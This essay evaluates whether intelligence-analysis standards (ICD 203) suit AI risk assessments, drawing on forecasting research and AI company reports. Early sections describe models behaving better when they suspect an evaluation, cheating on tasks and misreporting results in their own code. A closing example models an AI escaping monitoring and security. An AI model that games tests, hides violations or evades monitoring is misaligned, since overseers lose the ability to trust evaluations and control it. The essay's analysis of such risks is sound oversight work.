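The linchpin assumption is that the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. There is good reason to question it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and could behave well anyway. But suspicion this common makes the assumption hard to check. In a test with 100 cases, only about four would show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it broke the rules in 31% of those, ten times the rate in Anthropic's sandbox test, testers would expect to see about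 one violation.

At least four explanations could account for the good results, and each has a different indicator:

| Explanation | Indicator that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training made the model respect limits in general | Violations stay rare in real use and in unfamiliar kinds of test |
| The model behaves better when it suspects a test | Violations increase when testers remove signs of a test |
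| Training taught the model to avoid only this kind of violation | Violations are rare in sandbox tests but common in other tasks |
| The model hides its violations better | Human reviewers find violations that automated graders missed |

Some evidence on these explanations already exists for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which the model cheated on a task 34% of the time when given the opportunity. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt also stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This supports the explanation that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, although peralice calls the work very tentative and measured the effect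 in only one environment.

The same experiments offer some support for the other two worrying explanations. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark, but it did cheat on a separate programming task with a flawed scoring system. When graders flagged some of its solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected the graders were wrong, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Anyone who trusted its account of the work would have missed the error.

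Some evidence also suggests that test awareness is not the whole explanation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator looks inside the model for signs that it thinks it is being tested. Awareness that seemed to shape a substantive choice appeared in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, yet the two models did almost equally well in the sandbox test. If awareness were the main reason for good behaviour, one might expect the more aware model to do better, though at 3% there was little room for improvement.

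Better training probably explains some of the fall from 39%, and test awareness may too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness made newer models behave better. The easiest way to make progress would be to run the sandbox test twice, once with a sentence telling the model it is being tested and once with as few signs of a test as possible.

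ICD 203 also requires analysts to say what would follow if the linchpin assumption failed. As a rough illustration, suppose that test awareness cut violations in the sandbox about fivefold, as it did for cheating in peralice's experiment. The rate for an unsuspecting model would then be about 15%, which is still well below the 39% for Mythos 5, but few readers would find it reassuring. The risk rating might still hold, because it also depends on how likely Anthropic is to catch a violation before it does serious harm. But the linchpin assumption would then be that monitoring works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the AISI researchers expected.

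### How much of this Anthropic already does

Anthropic already follows several of these rules, especially the one on assumptions. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, an assumption that many assessments would leave unstated. A section on limitations covers ways the argument could fail, including that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

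The report would still benefit from a source summary statement. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It is supported by four subclaims with weaker conclusions, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that such misalignment went unnoticed, and the four subclaims would separately lower it to 30%, 30%, 40% and 40%. If they are independent, together they lower it to about 8%. If they mostly repeat each other, it stays closer to 30%. Two of the subclaims rest on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment of the current ones. Both presumably depend heavily on tests, so models that recognise when they are being tested could undermine both at once.

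Anthropic also discloses in the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations itself, and it includes sections on the blind spots of its automated audit and the reliability of its alignment assessment. It does less to compare explanations. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring how often Mythos 5.2 notices tests, but finds little or no estimate of how noticing a test changes the model's behaviour. Readers need that estimate to choose between the explanations above.

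Indicators are another weak point. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026), tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low but calls such ratings "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also asks Anthropic what test result would have crossed its higher risk threshold for biological weapons. A company that named such a result before testing would find it harder to explain away a bad score.

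Anthropic explains changed judgments, as standard 7 requires. The Mythos 5.1 card, published on 1 September, said that Anthropic now rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It referred to Anthropic's August report and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that the rating remained low and referred readers to the August report.

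### Changed forecasts and disagreements between forecasters

Standard 7, on explaining changes in judgment, also applies to forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

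The paper does most of what the standard requires by stating the old and new judgments and the main new evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Under ICD 203, it should also explain how that evidence led to the new dates. When a forecast moves this far mainly because of one estimate, readers need to know how much it would move back if the estimate were wrong, or if other laboratories were not speeding up.

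Standard 7 also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements with other analysts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047 for a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Comparing 2027 directly with 2050 would be misleading, since AI might replace AI researchers long before it could do every other office job. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before much of the year's progress, and asked for a date assuming the milestone would arrive this century.

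The forecasts disagree even after allowing for these differences. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is much closer to the panel's, and arguably harder, yet the forecasts are still about two decades apart. An official who read only one of them would not know how contested the subject is. A good summary would include both, explain the differences in definition and timing, and identify the evidence that would bring the two groups closer together.

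### Whether to require structured techniques

Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for tasks such as comparing explanations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, says that such techniques are not yet widely used in AI risk assessment.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a procedure for imagining possible futures, which is part of what ICD 203 means by analysis of alternatives. One group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each scenario is, and decision-makers combine the results. The paper recommends keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. The procedure could reveal dangers that nobody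 has thought to test for, but the paper supports it with a mathematical model, not a trial.

The best-known technique for comparing explanations is analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a grid, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

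Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses technique have been disappointing. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task where the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

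Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, also compared analysts who had recently learned the technique with others from the same cohort who had not. Those who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers cut the average error by 61% with two simple calculations, first adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining the estimates of several analysts.

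These were small trials of one technique on artificial problems, so they do not show that considering alternatives is useless. An AI company should still have to name the other plausible explanations for a good test result and say what evidence would distinguish them. But the trials give regulators little reason to require a particular grid or procedure. It would probably be more useful to have several people independently estimate each explanation's probability, then adjust and combine their estimates.

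## Whether the standards improve analysis and whether intelligence is a fair comparison

The case for applying ICD 203 to AI risk assumes that the standards improve intelligence analysis and that people who assess AI face the same problem as intelligence analysts. Surprisingly little evidence supports the first assumption. Testing it requires checking whether reviewers can agree on which reports meet the standards, whether those reports are more accurate, and whether analysts follow the standards.

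### Whether reviewers agree

ODNI's reviewers use an official scale to grade a report on each tradecraft standard, usually from poor (0) to excellent (3). Marcoci and colleagues had postgraduate students in London use a simplified version to grade reports about invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement between graders using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated.

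In the first experiment, 41 students read the scale for about half an hour and then graded 27 reports, with three students grading each report. Agreement was only 0.29. This counts against critics who call the standards mere common sense, because people applying common sense should have agreed more often. In the second experiment, another 36 students first practiced in small groups that had to agree on a grade for a sample report. Agreement among three graders was then 0.61, which the researchers call good.

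The improvement is uncertain. Only ten reports in the second experiment had three graders, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers also chose to reuse the reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would likely have risen a little without any training.

Other evidence also suggests that practice helps. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) trained two graders in several rounds and refined the instructions after each. The graders reached 0.84 on a similar measure. A regulator could probably grade AI companies' risk reports consistently, but it would need several reviewers for each report, and they would have to practise together first.

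The regulator would also have to decide how to combine the grades. When Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, agreement among the untrained students fell to about zero. But if the grades were simply added up, a company could make up for a poor description of its tests with clear prose and good charts. A minimum grade on each important standard would prevent this.

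### Whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate

Manger and van der Weide provide the most direct evidence. They graded 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Netherlands armed forces on seven of the nine standards, and checked whether the forecast events had happened. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 25% forecast scores 0.06 if the event does not happen and 0.56 if it does.

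Reports with higher grades had somewhat better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.36, since lower Brier scores are better). The link was stronger when the researchers checked only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. In a random pair of one successful and one failed forecast, the successful one would come from the better-graded report about three times in four. Forecasts of roughly even odds came from reports with lower grades than the successes, and those events happened only 28% of the time. Many of the trainees who made these forecasts were probably using "even chance" to avoid a decision, which goes against standard 8.

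However, four of the seven standards had no significant relationship with the accuracy of the probabilities. These were describing sources, separating information from assumptions, analysing alternatives, and relevance to the customer. AI risk assessments seem to need the first three most. Those three may still be worth adopting because they let readers check a judgment, even if they don't make it more accurate.

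The study also cannot show that following the standards caused the better forecasts. More able trainees may both write better reports and forecast better. Testing for causation would require randomly assigning analysts to work with or without the standards.

Working analysts can forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit and found that 94% were on the right side of 50%. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. But the unit was not working under ICD 203, and it put a number on most of its forecasts, which the directive does not require. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the American standards improve analysis.

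American reports did worse in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018). Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports published between 2012 and 2014, when the first version of ICD 203 was in force. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with prices on a prediction market where intelligence staff bet points on the same questions. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.42 for the reports and 0.30 for the market.

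Neither result is impressive. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered "no" to every question would have had an average gap of about 0.18. Nobody knew in advance how few would happen, but both the reports and the market seem to have overestimated how often dramatic events occur. The readers also struggled to tell what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points.

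Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and argued that the comparison was unfair to the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts before reading each report, and these seem to have influenced what they thought the report implied. Mandel's Brier scores show the difficulty:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
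| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers working alone were about as accurate as the market, so the market's method was not clearly better. Their forecasts after reading the reports were the most accurate of all, though they could also use news that had appeared since the reports came out. Stastny and Lehner also found 37 cases in which a reader moved away from a report's forecast after reading it, and in 32 of those the reader became more accurate. This suggests that the analysis in the reports may have been better than their conclusions. If the same is true of AI risk assessments, giving the evidence and reasoning in full could help readers even when the headline rating is wrong.

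Mandel proposes a fairer trial in which some analysts answer a set of questions using ICD 203's seven terms, others answer using numbers, and the same questions are put to the market. No such trial seems to have been published, and the agencies may be reluctant to run one. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) reports that many in the intelligence community resist measuring accuracy and prefer critical review. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Fingar, who led the work on the directive, once said that data on thousands of products showed analysis was improving. Marcoci and colleagues ask in what sense it was improving, and a product can get better grades without becoming more accurate.

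Without such tracking, warnings against bias could do harm. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that analysts who constantly hear warnings about overconfidence will become underconfident. The Canadian analysts were indeed underconfident, particularly on difficult and important questions. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from about 13 percentage points to 4. AI developers could do the same for forecasts that resolve quickly, such as how a new model will score on a dangerous-capability test, but only if they record and check them.

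### Whether analysts follow the standards

Most evidence about compliance is opinion. The former analyst who proposed four probability bands in The Cipher Brief has written and edited thousands of assessments and says that only "a tiny percentage" used ICD 203's probability framework. By this account, analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely" without the official ranges in mind. The best work is also often a quick email or phone call to the customer, where the former analyst considers a seven-point scale out of place. This is one person's recollection, offered in support of a proposal to change the scale. But if it is even roughly right, readers who look up the official meaning of "likely" may be misled.

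Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", but it calls for keeping the standards and modernising them. For example, it says analysts who use AI tools should describe the data, the prompts and their reasons for choosing a model. AI risk assessments need the same rule because evaluators often use one model to grade another. The piece also warns that high-quality visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. A neat chart of benchmark scores could easily mislead readers of an AI risk assessment in the same way.

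Manger and van der Weide describe the view of John Gentry, a critic of the post-2004 reforms, that the standards have improved the work of new and weak analysts but give experienced ones little guidance. They add that there is no meaningful empirical evidence for this view. If Gentry is right, that might be a reason for AI companies to adopt the standards, since AI risk assessment is a new field and many of the people writing the assessments are beginners.

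### Independence and the ombuds

Good analysis is not much use if officials have already decided what to do. Before the invasion of Iraq, an American official who had met the source known as Curve Ball raised doubts about his credibility. Marcoci and colleagues quote a senior CIA officer's reply: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". An AI safety team could face the same attitude if its company has already announced a release date.

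Analysts under such pressure can go to the ombuds, who under the 2004 Act can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and start inquiries into politicization. But the ombuds works inside the Director's office and cannot overrule the Director.

In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, saying it was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. In a memorandum dated 7 April, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, and the memorandum recorded their view that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate. In May, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

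Each side accused the other of politicizing intelligence. Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of the agencies. Critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome finding. They cited emails, reported by the *New York Times*, in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, asked for a rewrite so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". Kent's defenders said he wanted a fuller account of the gang and of earlier immigration policy.

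The standards did some good here. The memorandum kept its main conclusion and described the disagreement, so outsiders could later judge the dispute. But the standards did not protect the people in charge of the analysis. An ombuds could have investigated the dismissals and recommended a remedy, but the Director would have been free to ignore it.

If an AI company copies the ombuds role, its ombuds should therefore not report to the executive who decides on releases. The ombuds could instead report to independent directors and have a guaranteed right to take unresolved complaints to a regulator or outside evaluator. A scientific panel needs different protection because pressure on it is more likely to come from governments and its members' employers. It could publish members' financial interests, let its authors control the final text, and print dissents.

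### How far the two fields differ

Even if the standards work well in intelligence, they could still be a bad fit for AI. Intelligence analysts study governments that actively hide things. AI is hard to assess partly because it is new, but assessors also face concealment to some extent, since models can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test and developers have commercial reasons to withhold bad results. The bigger difference is that AI assessors can experiment. They can run the same model a thousand times, or change one sentence in the prompt and compare the results, whereas nobody could rerun Iraq in 2002 with a different leader. ICD 203 contains almost nothing about how to design an experiment, so AI assessors need other rules for things like sample sizes and control groups.

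Secrecy is another difference. Intelligence analysts describe their sources partly because readers cannot inspect them, while scientists can publish their data and let others repeat the work. Secrecy also makes the analysts' descriptions worse. The Dutch trainees got their lowest grades for sourcing, and Manger and van der Weide suspect that some were hiding details to protect their methods. AI is in between. Companies publish many results but keep their training data and internal logs private, so readers still need descriptions of those.

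Intelligence analysts also usually know who their readers are. According to the Cipher Brief article on modernisation, analysis is useful only if analysts have regular two-way contact with decision-makers. A public AI risk assessment has readers with very different needs, such as legislators, insurers and parents, and most of them cannot ask the author a question. A company could partly solve this by stating which decision an assessment is for. For example, deciding whether to release a model to the public in March requires different evidence from deciding whether the government should require a licence.

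A more serious problem is that intelligence analysts are supposed to inform policy without making it, while AI companies often set risk thresholds in advance and then judge whether their own models have crossed them. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model with more than a 5% chance of helping a novice build a weapon. If its assessors think the chance is 6%, they will be under pressure to find reasons to say 4%. ICD 203 helps by separating analysis from policy preferences, but it does not specify where a threshold should be or how sure a company should be that its model is below it. The company needs a separate rule to settle both, and preferably different people to apply it.

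The hardest difference is that many of the AI risks people worry about most have no precedent. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, argues that numerical probabilities are a poor fit for judgments with little history behind them. Levin imagines a man who has gone to 4 of the last 17 parties he was invited to, which suggests a 24% chance that he will go to the next one. But he went to 3 of the 5 that his wife's friends held, which suggests a 60% chance if they are hosting. If a colleague then invites him on a road trip for the first time, neither number is much help. Levin proposes that analysts map out their arguments and rate how certain these make them, instead of estimating a probability.

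But intelligence has this problem too. Manger and van der Weide had to exclude more than half of the available Dutch reports, mostly because they contained no checkable prediction. To address it, both fields can forecast the steps that would come before a catastrophe, such as models evading a certain kind of monitoring by next year. However, forecasting these steps well would be only weak evidence of skill at judging the catastrophe itself.

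The comparison seems fair for reporting uncertain evidence from interested parties. It is much weaker for designing tests and setting thresholds, where other models have more to offer.

### Scientific panels and engineering

One alternative is a scientific assessment like those of the IPCC. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, recommended broad reports led by the United Nations alongside a narrower independent report on advanced AI. Both efforts are now under way. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

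Scientific panels offer open review by many experts and a public account of where they agree, neither of which ICD 203 requires. They also have more legitimacy with countries that would not trust an assessment by one government or company. But they are slow, and they depend on published research, which can be out of date for a model released last month. ICD 203 is better suited to urgent questions because it directs analysts to deliver in time for a decision and to make judgments even when evidence is thin. Panels could borrow its rule on explaining changed judgments, since readers will compare each annual report with the last.

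Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear power stations. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the probabilities. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance each year that a model tries to copy itself out of a company's servers, a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 5% chance that the remaining security then fails. The annual risk of escape is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%. If whatever defeats the monitoring also always defeats the remaining security, the risk is 1%, twenty times higher.

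ICD 203 has no method for producing such a number or for finding which safeguard matters most. But the calculation can't be more accurate than its inputs, and it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of. Engineers can get many of the inputs for a nuclear power station from decades of records on pumps and valves, whereas the 10% chance of an attempted escape by an AI would mostly be someone's judgment. Readers would need to know whose judgment it was, what evidence it was based on and how confident they were.
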